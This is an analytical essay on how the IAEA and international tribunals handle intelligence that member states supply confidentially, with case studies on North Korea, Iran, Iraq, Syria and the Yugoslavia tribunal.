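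They set out a government's choice as a short decision tree, which the American satellite pictures of North Korea in 1992 can illustrate. The government first asks whether exposing the violation would bring a benefit. If not, it stays silent. Washington saw a benefit because it wanted other governments to press North Korea over its missing plutonium. The government then asks whether wide release would do it harm. If not, it publishes the evidence. Publishing the pictures would have shown every country with something to hide how much an American satellite could see. Last, the government asks whether some organisation can both protect the evidence and assess it credibly. If none can, it usually keeps the evidence to itself. By 1992 the IAEA was at least willing to try, and Washington gave it the pictures.

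The organisation must then receive and protect the material, vet it, and publish its conclusions. In the simplest case, a state briefs a few senior officials, who lock any papers left behind in a safe. An organisation that handles more material needs classification rules, lists of authorised staff, penalties for leaks, and sometimes a separate computer system. One secretariat employee described such a system to Carnegie and Carson.

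The protection does not have to be perfect. A government shares intelligence when it expects to gain more from incriminating the accused state than it loses when others adapt to the disclosure, so an organisation that only reduces that loss will still receive some evidence that would otherwise have stayed secret. One official told Carnegie and Carson that members expected a few states known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems. Carnegie and Carson reply that the system still kept out nearly everyone else. This is reassuring only if the accused state is neither one of those few nor friendly with one of them.

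They also found that the organisations they studied rarely leak. Their evidence includes interviews with practitioners, who are well placed to know but have an interest in saying that leaks are rare. Excerpts from the IAEA's internal assessment of Iran did become public in 2009, although that was the agency's own analysis rather than raw intelligence from a member state.

The staff vet the material by comparing it with whatever else they have. In the North Korean case, the IAEA had its own analyses of plutonium and waste, and its inspectors had seen a waste site with a similar layout in Iraq. Carnegie and Carson add that a record of rejecting faulty information helps, because it shows members that the staff do not take allegations at face value. An organisation with inspectors can also treat a disclosure as a tip and look for fresh evidence, whereas one without them can only compare it with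 other material that states have volunteered or outside groups have published.

Finally, the organisation tells its members its conclusions but leaves out the sensitive details. It may write two versions of a report and restrict the full one to a few staff. If inspectors have found new evidence by following a tip, the organisation can publish that evidence without mentioning the tip.

North Korea fits this last stage poorly. The IAEA showed the satellite pictures to the Board in closed session, so 35 governments saw intelligence that the channel was supposed to keep confidential. Presumably someone in Vienna or Washington judged that the Secretariat's word alone would not win support for an unprecedented demand. If members insist on seeing the evidence before they act, a confidential channel lowers the adaptation cost much less than the theory assumes.

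### Fourteen nuclear programmes

Carnegie and Carson tested the argument on the IAEA in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) by comparing the years before and after the agency's reforms of the early 1990s. They report the same findings in a chapter of the book, *Nuclear Proliferation* (2020). They expected that once the agency could protect intelligence better, governments would share more of it, especially about their rivals, and violators would find it harder to keep secret facilities running.

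No public register of intelligence disclosures exists, so Carnegie and Carson compiled new data from documents. Their replication files draw on the CIA's online reading room, the US National Archives, the IAEA, the Wilson Center's digital archive and the National Security Archive, a private collection of declassified papers. They found that governments shared more intelligence after the reforms and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

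The analysis is meant to cover every case of proliferation. The book has case studies of fourteen countries. The table below sorts them by whether the years studied fall before or after the reforms.

| Years studied | Countries |
|---|---|
| Over by 1991 | Algeria (1983–1991), Argentina (1978–1990), Brazil (1970–1990), India (1970–1974), Iraq (1975–1991), South Africa (1970–1991), South Korea (1970–1981), Taiwan (1970–1976 and 1987–1988) |
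| Before and after | Iran (1974–1979 and 1984–2015), Israel (1970–2015), Libya (1970–2003), North Korea (1970–2006), Pakistan (1972–1998) |
| Entirely after | Syria (2000–2007) |

Only five countries appear on both sides of the change, so much of the comparison is between different countries in different decades. Two of the five, Israel and Pakistan, were American partners, and the theory predicts little sharing of intelligence about partners in any period. The finding therefore rests mostly on Iran, Libya and North Korea, with Syria as a late addition. That is little evidence for a precise estimate, and the finding is better understood as a pattern across a few countries' histories.

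The count of disclosures has its own weaknesses. Apart from the IAEA's papers, the documents come from American collections, so they show more of what Washington shared than of what Moscow or Beijing did. Many secret papers from after 1991 were still closed when Carnegie and Carson did their research, so the count would miss some later disclosures. But the IAEA came to mention member states' information openly in its reports, as it did over Iran, which makes later disclosures easier to find than earlier ones. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

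A bigger problem is that much else changed in the same few years. The Cold War ended, and the discovery of Iraq's programme alarmed governments and the agency. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their suspected programmes around 1990 for reasons that had little to do with secrecy at the agency, so the number of suspected facilities would have fallen anyway. Safeguards were also changing in other ways, as Hibbs describes, and from 1997 an additional protocol gave inspectors wider access in the states that accepted it.

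Carnegie and Carson discuss the end of the Cold War as a rival explanation. They argue that it mattered because it gave the agency political room to reform. Their comparison of American allies with other states helps separate the two explanations, because a general thaw should have increased sharing about all kinds of countries, whereas they expect an increase mainly about rivals. But with the Soviet Union gone, American officials also had more attention for Iran and North Korea, and they might have shared more about both even if the agency had become no better at keeping secrets.

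The book's evidence on trade partly avoids this difficulty. The World Trade Organization strengthened its protection of business secrets around the dispute over subsidies to Boeing and Airbus, long after the Cold War. Carnegie and Carson report that governments then disclosed more commercially sensitive information, and that trade grew in the industries where such information matters most. Secrecy does seem to lead governments to share more evidence in trade disputes. But a company's cost figures are a different kind of secret from an agent's name, and governments often disclose them to defend themselves rather than to accuse someone else.

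It is also unclear how much of the change at the IAEA came from secrecy. The Board's 1992 decision set no rules for protecting intelligence. Before 1991 the agency had hardly any use for a tip about an undeclared site, so governments may have started sharing intelligence simply because the agency had begun to use it.

Governments may also stay silent to protect the rules. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018) that publicity can weaken rules by revealing how common cheating is and making each violation look more threatening to other states. A confidential channel does not address this worry, because the organisation eventually publishes its conclusion. This worry may explain some of the silences before 1991, and better secrecy would not have ended those.

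### Secret evidence at the Yugoslavia tribunal

War crimes provide a second test, this time with a court as the receiving body. The United States helped to establish and fund the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, but at first refused to share intelligence that linked top leaders to atrocities. The lead prosecutor complained that without such evidence there would be no indictments. The legal scholar Chaumette notes that the tribunal's founders had not given it an efficient power to compel anyone to produce evidence, so it could do little about the refusal.

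Carnegie and Carson recount that when Germany released photographs taken by drones, Serbian leaders learned what their opponents could see and were able to go back and destroy mass graves. Going public in this case deprived the prosecution of some of the evidence it needed and alerted the targets to a method of surveillance.

The tribunal responded by offering governments more protection. It held more witness hearings behind closed doors, and it let prosecutors use intelligence as lead evidence, which points them to witnesses and documents they can bring to court. American officials began to share important findings, which helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević, the Yugoslav president, in May 1999. In the book's chapter on the subject, *War Crimes* (2020), Carnegie and Carson use archives and interviews to conclude that the protections led the United States to share considerable intelligence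 when it had a political interest in the prosecution, and that this increased arrests and indictments.

That condition seems to have mattered a great deal. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999, Washington and London promised in April to give the tribunal data on senior Yugoslavs, and the tribunal indicted Milošević in May. Its protections for confidential leads may well have been necessary, but they had been in place since the mid-1990s, years before the Americans helped prosecutors reach the head of state.

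The parallel tribunal for Rwanda offers similar evidence. The United States had friendly relations with Paul Kagame, whose Rwandan Patriotic Front had defeated the government responsible for the genocide. Investigators suspected some of the Front's soldiers of crimes too, but the tribunal never indicted any of them. Carnegie and Carson's theory would predict this, though a shortage of intelligence is not the only possible reason. Prosecutors also depended on the Front's government for access to witnesses, which gave it leverage over them.

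When prosecutors use intelligence as a lead to find a witness or a grave, they can build the case on what they find, and the defendant can contest that evidence in court. The IAEA's approach to Iran lacked this advantage, because Iran had to answer documents that the agency could not let it keep.

Confidentiality at the tribunal could also help a state that had something to hide. At Serbia's request, judges reportedly kept official minutes from the public under a rule protecting documents whose disclosure might harm national security. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, people considered those minutes key to an accurate picture of Serbia's part in the war.

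### Spies find, inspectors look

*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton, 2014) also centres on using intelligence as a lead. It argues that national intelligence agencies and international inspectorates are each strong where the other is weak. Intelligence agencies are flexible and better at finding the first signs of a hidden programme. Inspectors are less likely to find one unaided, but because other states see them as legitimate, they can visit a site and confirm or disprove an allegation.

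Acton notes that arms control agreements generally permit states to share intelligence with inspectors, a controversial practice that appears to have become more common, particularly over Iran. It creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors, but Acton considers it critical to effective verification and wants governments to make it more common and less controversial.

This argument requires less trust than Carnegie and Carson's, because nobody has to take a tip on faith if inspectors can check it on site. An innocent state also gets a chance to clear its name, which it would not have if the accusation stayed in a confidential file or circulated privately among its rivals.

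But the argument depends on access, and legitimacy did not get inspectors into the buried sites in North Korea. It got them into the suspect building at Parchin only after Iran had spent more than three years altering the site. Acton's division of labour also works better for questions that inspectors can answer by visiting a site. They can check whether a plant exists, but an engineer's drawing from 2003 may not correspond to anything they could still visit.

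### Choosing what to reveal

No confidentiality system obliges a government to use it. Carnegie and Carson include this in their theory, assuming that governments protect themselves and their friends, so a better channel will mostly bring in evidence about rivals. Nobody outside a government can see what it has withheld. Carnegie and Carson point out that if France gave a court evidence against one Serbian leader, others could not know whether it had kept back evidence against another.

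This gives well-informed states what Carnegie and Carson call a subtle form of power. Without threatening or bribing anyone, they can influence which violations an organisation examines. Few states have this power, because intelligence is concentrated in powerful states and regional powers that invest heavily in collecting it. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of their book in Ethics & International Affairs, reports that Carnegie and Carson identify the United States as the state that shares intelligence most often with the IAEA and link this to closer scrutiny of Iran than of Pakistan.

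Carnegie and Carson also concede a loss of accountability, because members have to accept judgements based on evidence they cannot see, which makes corruption or bad reasoning harder to detect. They think an organisation could become either more or less independent. It may have plenty of information on some cases and almost none on others, depending on what a few states choose to provide. But its staff gain influence, because they alone have seen all the evidence behind a conclusion and other governments must trust them to have weighed it fairly.

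They accept these drawbacks mainly because, without a confidential channel, governments would usually withhold much of their evidence about rivals too, and violators of every kind would have less to fear. Selective enforcement may still deter some cheating. They also observe that a government usually has more influence over an ally than over a rival, so it may be able to change the ally's behaviour privately. This makes the imbalance in what governments report to an organisation somewhat less damaging, but only if they do press their allies.

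Carnegie and Carson respond to the worry that selective disclosure will ruin an organisation's reputation for neutrality by distinguishing fair analysis from a balanced supply of information. The distinction is sound but limited. A judge can decide every case correctly even if the police bring cases against only one gang, but the other gangs' absence from the court's records would be weak evidence of their innocence. A state's absence from the IAEA's reports is equally weak evidence that it has kept the rules.

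They add that outsiders rarely know who disclosed what, so an organisation's reputation may survive an unbalanced supply of intelligence. This may be true, but it doesn't show that people should trust the organisation. The secrecy can also fail, as it did when newspapers identified the source of the Iranian documents in 2005. Their better argument is that an organisation that values its reputation can reject evidence it finds unconvincing and tighten its procedures, and they describe episodes in which organisations did so.

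Such procedures are less useful against selection within a single case. A government decides which countries to report and also which papers about a country to hand over. If it leaves out a page that supports an innocent explanation, careful and impartial staff may still reach the wrong conclusion from the rest. Another state's intelligence or an inspection might fill the gap. Otherwise, the accused state is the most likely to know what is missing, but it may be unable to point this out unless the agency lets it study the file.

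## The charge that the agency launders one side's case

Iran has complained since 2008 that it could not study the file against it. Russia, the journalist Gareth Porter, and Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who became a director at the IAEA, have related objections to how the Secretariat handles intelligence. These criticisms often appear together, although the critics disagree about what the agency did wrong and even about whether Iran was guilty.

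Porter goes furthest. In *Manufactured Crisis* (2014), a Harper's interview about his book of the same name, he agreed that Iran had never had a nuclear weapons programme. He says that Israel forged the laptop documents and that they reached German intelligence through the Mojahedin-e-Khalq, an armed group of Iranian exiles. Kelley, by contrast, suspects that Iran may have a continuing weapons programme, but he wants the case made from current, solid information and not from "recycled, discredited data".

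Russia accepts that the Secretariat may use information from other states. Iran told the Board in November 2011 that the agency's task was merely to verify declared material. RUSI's *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility* describes how Iran has gone on criticising the agency since Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Iran likes to speak for the Non-Aligned Movement, which has over a hundred mostly developing member countries, but the movement has been more careful. In *Safeguards* (2014), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT asked for factual, technically based reports and insisted that inspectors be the first to report any breach, but did not mention intelligence.

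### The case for forgery

In 2010 Porter listed eight signs that the documents were fake, and two of them deserve more attention than the missing classification marks. The first is the shape of the warhead. The drawings show the conical nose of the original Shahab-3, but in August 2004 Iran tested a new missile with a nose shaped like a baby's bottle. Michael Elleman, who led the writing of a study of Iranian missiles, said the redesign began two to five years before that test. The warhead papers begin in March 2003. Porter asks why a secret team would be fitting a bomb into a nose the military had already abandoned, and points out that a forger working before the test could not have known about the new nose. Heinonen told Porter that the warhead group worked apart from the regular missile programme. Porter replied that one of the papers is a letter in which the group's head asks a missile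 manufacturer for data.

Porter's other good point is about the number of an ore-processing project, 5/15, which the documents describe as part of the military programme. Iran produced records showing that its civilian atomic energy organisation had chosen that number in August 1999, more than two years before the warhead programme formally began, and the agency accepted the records.

Both puzzles are real, but neither is decisive. Engineers may study a warhead for the missile they have while its successor is still in development, and the missile makers may not have told an outside team about the new design. The number is less strange if the military programme absorbed older projects, as the Secretariat's history of the programme would allow. Porter also has trouble explaining evidence that did not come from the laptop, such as the agency's three separate routes to the foreign explosives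 expert. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic* treats Iran's covert weapons programme as a known fact, and the Belfer Center's *Reading the IAEA's Report on Possible Military Dimensions in Iran's Nuclear Program* praises the 2015 assessment that found one. But both rely on the agency's own work, so they add expert agreement more than new evidence.

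Peter Jenkins, British ambassador to the IAEA until 2006, takes a middle position in *IAEA Intelligence Acquisition Practices*. He writes that there is no proof that anyone fabricated any of the information. But somebody had sabotaged Iran's centrifuges, and there were hints that a hostile service had ordered the killing of its scientists. Jenkins wonders whether states willing to do that would have hesitated to forge a document. That seems a good reason to want the agency's checks to be strong, but not to assume that they failed.

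### The State-level concept

For decades the agency planned its inspections by type of plant, so it treated similar plants alike in every country. After Iraq the Secretariat began to look at each country as a whole, and from 2004 it called this the "State-level concept". Staff gathered everything they knew about a state, worked out how it might obtain material for a bomb, and tailored inspections to those routes. Rockwood, in *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, gives an example from her years as an IAEA lawyer. If the agency was confident that a country had no hidden reprocessing plant, it could inspect a power reactor there once a year instead of four times. This mattered because the agency had more and more material to inspect and no bigger budget. By 2014 it had tailored plans for 53 states and meant to write them for the rest.

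"Everything they knew" included third-party information. No one seriously challenged the concept until Russia did in 2012. This surprised Rockwood, since Russia had backed the earlier reforms and, as a recognised nuclear power, has no comprehensive safeguards agreement of its own. Hibbs points to several grievances. Moscow objected to the agency's use of intelligence in its 2011 report on Iran and to its handling of information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. American intelligence about a secret enrichment plant at Fordow had also surprised Moscow in 2009. In July 2012 President Vladimir Putin told Russia's ambassadors to defend national interests more vigorously, and Hibbs (2014) writes in *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* that the diplomats in Vienna took note. They had already changed the Secretariat's phrase "information-driven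 safeguards" to "intelligence-driven".

The Secretariat was partly to blame for this, because it had renamed the reform several times without explaining it well. In September 2012 the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, asked for a report on the reform. Two months later officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a graph of nuclear yield calculations to the Associated Press. Hibbs thinks the agency had probably already seen and evaluated the graph. Within days Soltanieh told the Board that Western countries wanted intelligence-driven safeguards so that they could enter the "national security domain" of developing states.

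Amano's report of August 2013 was 11 pages long and left many members unsatisfied. The Secretariat held six technical meetings in the first seven months of 2014 and then issued a much longer paper, the *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). In it, the Secretariat promised that the concept would create no new obligations for states and that political considerations would play no part in tailoring safeguards to each state. In September the General Conference adopted a resolution by consensus requiring close consultation with each state over its plan. Russia welcomed all this but did not get the rules on intelligence it wanted.

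### Russia's rule and the replies to it

Grigory Berdennikov, Russia's governor at the IAEA, set out those rules at a symposium in Vienna that October. Arms Control Law's *Statement by Russian Representative to the IAEA Grigory Berdennikov* (2014) reproduces the speech. Berdennikov agreed that the Secretariat had the right to use all relevant information but denied that members had given it a "blank check". He said it should disclose the source of anything other than its own inspection results and be ready to defend the information's credibility in an open discussion at the Board. He also said it should use third-party information only if the supplier had provided it officially and openly, and that every accused state should have the right to defend itself in public.

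Taken literally, this rule would close the confidential channel, because a government could not openly hand over an agent's report without exposing the agent. Maslov and Ustinov proposed a milder version in 2020, under which the Secretariat should use third-party information in planning inspections, and especially in drawing conclusions, only if it is ready to defend that information in an open discussion with members. They do not ask the Secretariat to name the source. It might defend the information by explaining its reasoning and the corroboration it had found for itself, though a sceptical governor would first ask how anyone obtained the information.

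Western governments rejected the idea. According to Maslov and Ustinov, these governments called it "micromanagement" and a sign of distrust in the Secretariat. They also say that in 2018 Christopher Ford, a US Assistant Secretary of State, accused Russia of trying to undermine the agency's ability to evaluate all available information. The objection that the idea shows distrust is weak, because an inspectorate exists for states that distrust each other. The need to protect sources is a stronger objection, and even Jenkins, who sympathises with the critics, concedes that this need may be hard to reconcile with transparency and due process.

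The Secretariat answered the charge in 2014 by describing its procedures for the first time. For each state, a group of staff under a country officer assesses all the information together. Its report goes through a divisional review, then to a director, then to a departmental committee and a quality-control section. When third-party information raises a concern, the IAEA always approaches the state first, and this usually settles the matter. The agency added that some third-party information had proved accurate and some had proved not to be credible.

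This is more scrutiny than critics usually acknowledge. But all these reviewers belong to the Department of Safeguards, and the Secretariat described no outside test of the department's judgement before it reached the Director General. The Secretariat also did not disclose how many allegations it had rejected. Its remark that third-party information is "a very small part" of what it holds is true but not very informative, because states send in around 700,000 accounting entries a year and a single warhead drawing may matter more than any of them.

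Maslov and Ustinov exaggerate in the other direction when they write that third-party information was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance, which they list as Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Rockwood notes that Romania's new government reported its predecessor's breach itself, and the case against North Korea began with the agency's own samples. Syria supports their argument better. Israel bombed a building there in 2007 that the Secretariat later judged was "very likely" a reactor. Hibbs (2020) recounts in *Iran on the Boil in the IAEA Boardroom* that Russia deplored that finding and in June 2011 voted with China against referring Syria to the Security Council.

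### Evidence the accused cannot examine

In October 2008 Iran asked how anyone could accuse a country without giving it original documents and then expect it to prove its innocence. Porter makes the same complaint about the burden of proof. In August 2009 the agency reasoned that Iran should discuss the engineering studies in the documents, since it admitted working on the Shahab-3, so that the agency could exclude a nuclear payload. Iran would have had to open up part of its missile programme to prove that it had not worked on such a payload.

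Any body that relies on secret evidence will face some of this. One reason, which Porter himself reports, is that intelligence services strip seals and markings from stolen documents, and sometimes retype them, because small differences between copies can reveal which copy leaked. In 2009 The Times of London published what looked like a photocopy of an Iranian document, and one of its columnists later explained that it was a retyped version. Retyping protects the agent but removes the details an outsider would use to test the document. Porter has a stronger case when he asks why the agency did not insist on seeing the originals. When he asked Heinonen whether it had requested them, Heinonen declined to answer.

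The lack of a procedure is the IAEA's own problem. *Rauf and Kelley on the PMD Report and the IAEA Intel Problem* (Arms Control Law, 2015) quotes Kelley and Tariq Rauf, who had worked in the agency's external relations division, on how intelligence arrives. They say a state gives it to a special assistant in the Director General's office or to the head of the Safeguards Department, or holds a closed briefing at its embassy. No established process then brings it before the Board or the accused state. Rauf and Kelley knew of no occasion since 1993 when the Secretariat had shown the Board a member's classified satellite pictures, although Heinonen's 2008 briefing on the Iranian documents was fairly similar.

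They recommend copying the bodies that oversee the bans on chemical weapons and nuclear tests. There, an accusing state presents its evidence to an executive council and the accused state answers. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the council can then stop a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection requested by another state. Under the test ban, the council must approve any inspection. Iran had pointed to the chemical weapons model in 2013 because it makes the accusing state, not the secretariat, responsible for the allegation.

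This would at least identify who was making each accusation. But the procedure is for deciding whether inspectors should visit a place, and much of the Iranian file was about designs and experiments from years before. A government that had to present its evidence to a full council would also face the disclosure dilemma again. National courts have tried compromises, such as letting a security-cleared lawyer see secret evidence on the accused's behalf. Neither Russia nor Rauf and Kelley proposed anything like that for the IAEA.

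### Suppliers and their friends

Israel is a poor example of a country that escapes scrutiny, though it is often used as one. *Ten Lessons from September's IAEA Diplomacy* (Hibbs, 2010) reports that Iran and Syria attacked Amano's hands-off approach to Israel in 2010, with support in the Non-Aligned Movement. But Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and has no duty to put all its nuclear material under safeguards, so the agency could not find it in breach of that duty however much intelligence it received. The same is true of Pakistan, which reviewers of Carnegie and Carson's book contrasted with Iran.

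South Korea and Egypt are better examples. Both were treaty members and American partners, and Hibbs includes both among the states that failed to declare some of their nuclear work, which in South Korea's case included laboratory experiments in enriching uranium. Neither is on Maslov and Ustinov's list of countries the Board reported for non-compliance. The small scale of the work may explain some of the difference, though that explanation might not persuade Syria. But the agency knew about these cases, so if anyone spared the two countries, it was the Board, and better rules on intelligence would not have changed its decision.

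States that supply intelligence can also choose when to release it. IAI, an Italian foreign-policy institute, argued in 2025 that Israel had released its intelligence on Iran selectively and gradually, which kept up international pressure and repeatedly prompted the agency to open inquiries. Any organisation that depends on volunteered evidence is vulnerable to this. Berdennikov pointed out that the older safeguards system was less vulnerable because the type of plant determined how often inspectors came. Under the State-level concept, a tip could affect routine inspections as well as special inquiries.

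Russia has used the channel too. Hibbs writes that it disclosed information about South Africa's former weapons programme in the early 1990s, and that in 2002 it gave the IAEA information supporting the agency's doubts about American claims that Iraq had restarted its weapons programme. The Iraqi case is encouraging because a government that was not among the accusers supplied evidence against the accusation. Other states could do the same, but few have intelligence services good enough to find such evidence.

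### Whose claim it is

Porter told Harper's that the IAEA was crucial in legitimising the accusations against Iran because people saw it as neutral. He also describes laundering that happens before information reaches the agency. He quotes two authors who interviewed American, British and Israeli officials in 2005 and concluded that Western services were passing information to the IAEA through Iranian opposition groups to protect their own sources. Porter counts the locations of Natanz and Arak, which the exiles announced in 2002, as information passed this way. Both plants turned out to be real, and inspectors could check them by visiting, even though the original source was hidden.

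When readers cannot check a claim themselves, it matters more whose word they are taking. Kelley (2015), in *The Missing Large Explosion Chamber at Parchin*, describes the 2011 annex as based on intelligence from "certain Member States", which the Secretariat had not named. The agency disclosed even less in 2020. After Israel had given it a stolen Iranian archive, it issued two reports on its requests for information and access in Iran, and according to Maslov and Ustinov, neither referred directly to the archive.

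Other evidence suggests that the agency does not simply pass on what it receives. In 2003 it showed that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forged. By Porter's account, a staff member did this with a few hours of internet research, after the agency had spent weeks asking the Americans for a copy. In September 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, complained at the United Nations that the agency had not asked Iran a single question about the archive. Amano replied that the agency took no information at face value. The Carnegie Endowment (2011) noted that the Secretariat also had Iraq in mind when it defended its sources in the 2011 annex.

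### The Amano cable

In late November 2010 WikiLeaks published a confidential American cable that critics have quoted ever since. The US Mission in Vienna's *IAEA* (2009), dated 16 October, describes meetings with Amano between his election and taking office. Amano thanked the ambassador, Glyn Davies, for American support. He said that the Group of 77 would need some concessions from him and was right to expect fairness and independence. But by the mission's account he placed himself "solidly in the U.S. court" on every major strategic question, including senior appointments and Iran's alleged weapons programme. He saw a need for some "constructive ambiguity" about his plans until he took over. He told American officials that he had discussed with Heinonen whether the agency should change how it wrote its reports on Iran and Syria.

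The cable is embarrassing for an inspectorate that depends on being seen as impartial, because its incoming head was telling one party to a dispute that he agreed with it, while planning to be vaguer in public. But the cable is an American account, written for officials in Washington who would have been glad to hear that their candidate was friendly. Fox News' *UN Nuke Chief Attacks Iran's Lack of Cooperation* reports that Amano, asked about the cable that December, refused to discuss it but said he would go on basing his reports on facts.

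Porter claims more than the October cable supports. He told Harper's that an earlier cable, from July 2009, revealed Amano's promise to side with Washington on Iran in return for help with the election. The October cable records thanks for past support but no such bargain. *WikiLeaks cable portrays IAEA chief as 'in US court' on Iran nuclear*, in The Christian Science Monitor, quotes a passage from the July cable in which Amano describes himself as a "neutral and impartial party" to Iran's safeguards agreement, not an intermediary.

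The October cable contains nothing about how Amano would judge a disputed document. Agency staff had drafted their own assessment of the Iranian material under ElBaradei, so the belief that it was credible did not start with Amano. The assessment issued under Amano in 2015 weakened several of the allegations. The cable is better evidence about his decision to publish in 2011, which ElBaradei had been unwilling to do. Other organisations whose members elect their head run a similar risk. The risk was greater at the IAEA because it had so few rules about intelligence. Hibbs observed in 2012 that the agency's credibility in judging intelligence rested on the Director General.

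### Inspectors as checkers of intelligence

Rauf and Kelley wrote that the IAEA "cannot serve as a feedback loop to intelligence agencies". An intelligence service with a doubtful report could pass it to the agency, wait for inspectors to visit the site, and learn from the published result whether its source was reliable. Berdennikov feared that some services would turn the Safeguards Department into their "branch". But Rauf and Kelley also say the agency must not rely on intelligence without confirming that it is authentic. It is hard to see how inspectors could do that without telling the supplier something about its source, and both men admit the agency is in a difficult position.

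Acton, by contrast, considers such checking the main benefit of cooperation between spies and inspectors. It becomes a problem when inspectors pursue a poor report for too long. Kelley (2013), in *Next Steps Forward for the IAEA and Iran*, thought this was happening at Parchin. He argued that repeated requests to visit a military site for "tenuous reasons" were irritating Iran and delaying wider talks, and that the agency should rethink the technical basis for the requests. The inspection in 2015 did not settle the matter, because Iran had altered the building by then.

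Iran's broader claim, that inspectors should check only declared material, has little support in the history of the agreements. Rockwood points out that the drafters of the model safeguards agreement in 1970 and 1971 rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a state had reported. Blix later compared checking only declared material to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. Russia does not accept Iran's claim either. Berdennikov said the Secretariat could assess signs of undeclared activity, provided it first asked the state for an explanation and went to the Board if the answer was unsatisfactory.

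Berdennikov's narrower concern is harder to answer. He welcomed an assurance in the 2014 paper that the agency's analysis of how a state might acquire a bomb would focus on nuclear material rather than weapon design. Inspectors have no test for a drawing of a warhead comparable to the tests they can run themselves on nuclear material. In February 2019, for example, they took six samples at a site near Tehran that Iran had never declared, which they had asked to visit because of the stolen archive, and the agency's laboratories found particles of processed uranium.

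## Whether inspectors can check what they are given

Many people on both sides of the argument would accept the process that produced those six samples. A government supplied a tip, inspectors went to the place, and the agency reported what its own laboratories had found. The principle is that intelligence may start an inquiry but must not be used to prove the charge. Blix came close to this principle in 1991, when he advised the Board neither to ignore intelligence nor to rely on it unconditionally. Acton's division of labour between spies and inspectors depends on it, and prosecutors at the Yugoslavia tribunal followed it when they used intelligence only to find witnesses and documents.

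The Russian diplomats Maslov and Ustinov hold a looser version of this view. They accept the use of third-party information and point out that in 2010 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed by consensus to call on one another to share such information with the IAEA when they suspected a breach. They object to how the agency handled Syria and Iran, where they think it based its conclusions mostly on what other states had supplied.

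The middle view is hard to apply when inspectors cannot get their own evidence. The agency must then either drop an accusation that may be true or assert more than it has checked. How often this happens depends a good deal on what the agency was given.

### Letters and addresses in Iraq

In September 2002 the British government announced that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, and in January 2003 President George W. Bush repeated the claim. The United States had copies of letters that seemed to record a sale of 500 tonnes of uranium by Niger, and it gave them to the IAEA on 4 February. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the letters were "not authentic".

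The agency had obtained genuine letters from several parts of Niger's government and compared their format, contents and signatures with those of the suspect letters. One suspect letter was dated October 2000 but carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency also asked Iraq for an explanation. Iraq described an official's tour of several African countries in February 1999, which it thought might have started the story. Outside experts agreed that the suspect letters were not genuine.

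The check took a month and worked partly because the forger had been careless, so it is little evidence that inspectors could catch a good forgery. It also worked because Niger, which was neither the accuser nor the accused, had real letters for comparison. The IAEA had no such neutral archive for the Iranian laptop documents, because Iran held the genuine letters of its Ministry of Defence.

Britain maintained that its own claim rested on other intelligence. The agency had refuted the letters, but not everything governments had said about Iraq and Africa.

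Tips about places were easier to check. Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 with the Security Council's authority to go anywhere without notice. The IAEA looked for nuclear work, while a UN commission under Blix, who had left the agency in 1997, looked for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. By 7 March the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites, including 21 it had not inspected before. Some were buildings that Iraq had put up or rebuilt since 1998, according to satellite images. The IAEA found no sign of revived nuclear work at any of the sites.

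Blix's commission received tips about sites from several intelligence services. Blix later said that the tips had led to something relevant in only three cases, and never to weapons of mass destruction. In January 2003 inspectors found some 2,000 pages of documents at an Iraqi scientist's home, mostly about lasers, including their use in enriching uranium. The IAEA read them within a month and told the Security Council that they did not change what the agency already knew about Iraq's laser programme.

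Inspectors could check a place more easily than they could check what people were doing there. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Council satellite pictures of a munitions depot and said that Iraq had cleaned it up before an inspection. Blix answered nine days later that the two pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions could just as easily have been routine.

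The IAEA made surprising progress on one question about intentions. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which American officials said were for centrifuges and Iraq said were for rockets. Inspectors examined the rocket programme, read its records and assessed how much redesign it would take to use the tubes in a centrifuge. ElBaradei reported that they had found no evidence of any use other than rockets. They could investigate this because centrifuges required tubes of certain dimensions and Iraq had let them question the engineers.

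The United States and its allies invaded that March. American-led investigators then spent about a year and a half searching the country and concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted its nuclear programme. Investigators can rarely check inspectors' findings against the truth afterwards, but this search showed that the inspectors had been right. The inspectors had also had better access than the IAEA can expect almost anywhere else.

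### Dair Alzour

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near the Euphrates at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria. The United States waited until 24 April 2008 to tell the IAEA that the building had been a nearly finished reactor, and showed photographs that appeared to come from inside. ElBaradei complained that the agency should have received the information before the bombing, when inspectors could have gone to look.

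Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. It had already cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building in its place. The inspectors still collected particles of chemically processed natural uranium, though Syria had declared no nuclear material there. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles. The agency judged this unlikely because of the particles' composition and shape.

Syria then refused to let inspectors return, examine the wreckage or visit three other places that might have been connected to the building, so the Secretariat had to work from the particles, the photographs, satellite images and the capacity of the site's water pumps. In May 2011, three years after the American briefing, it concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

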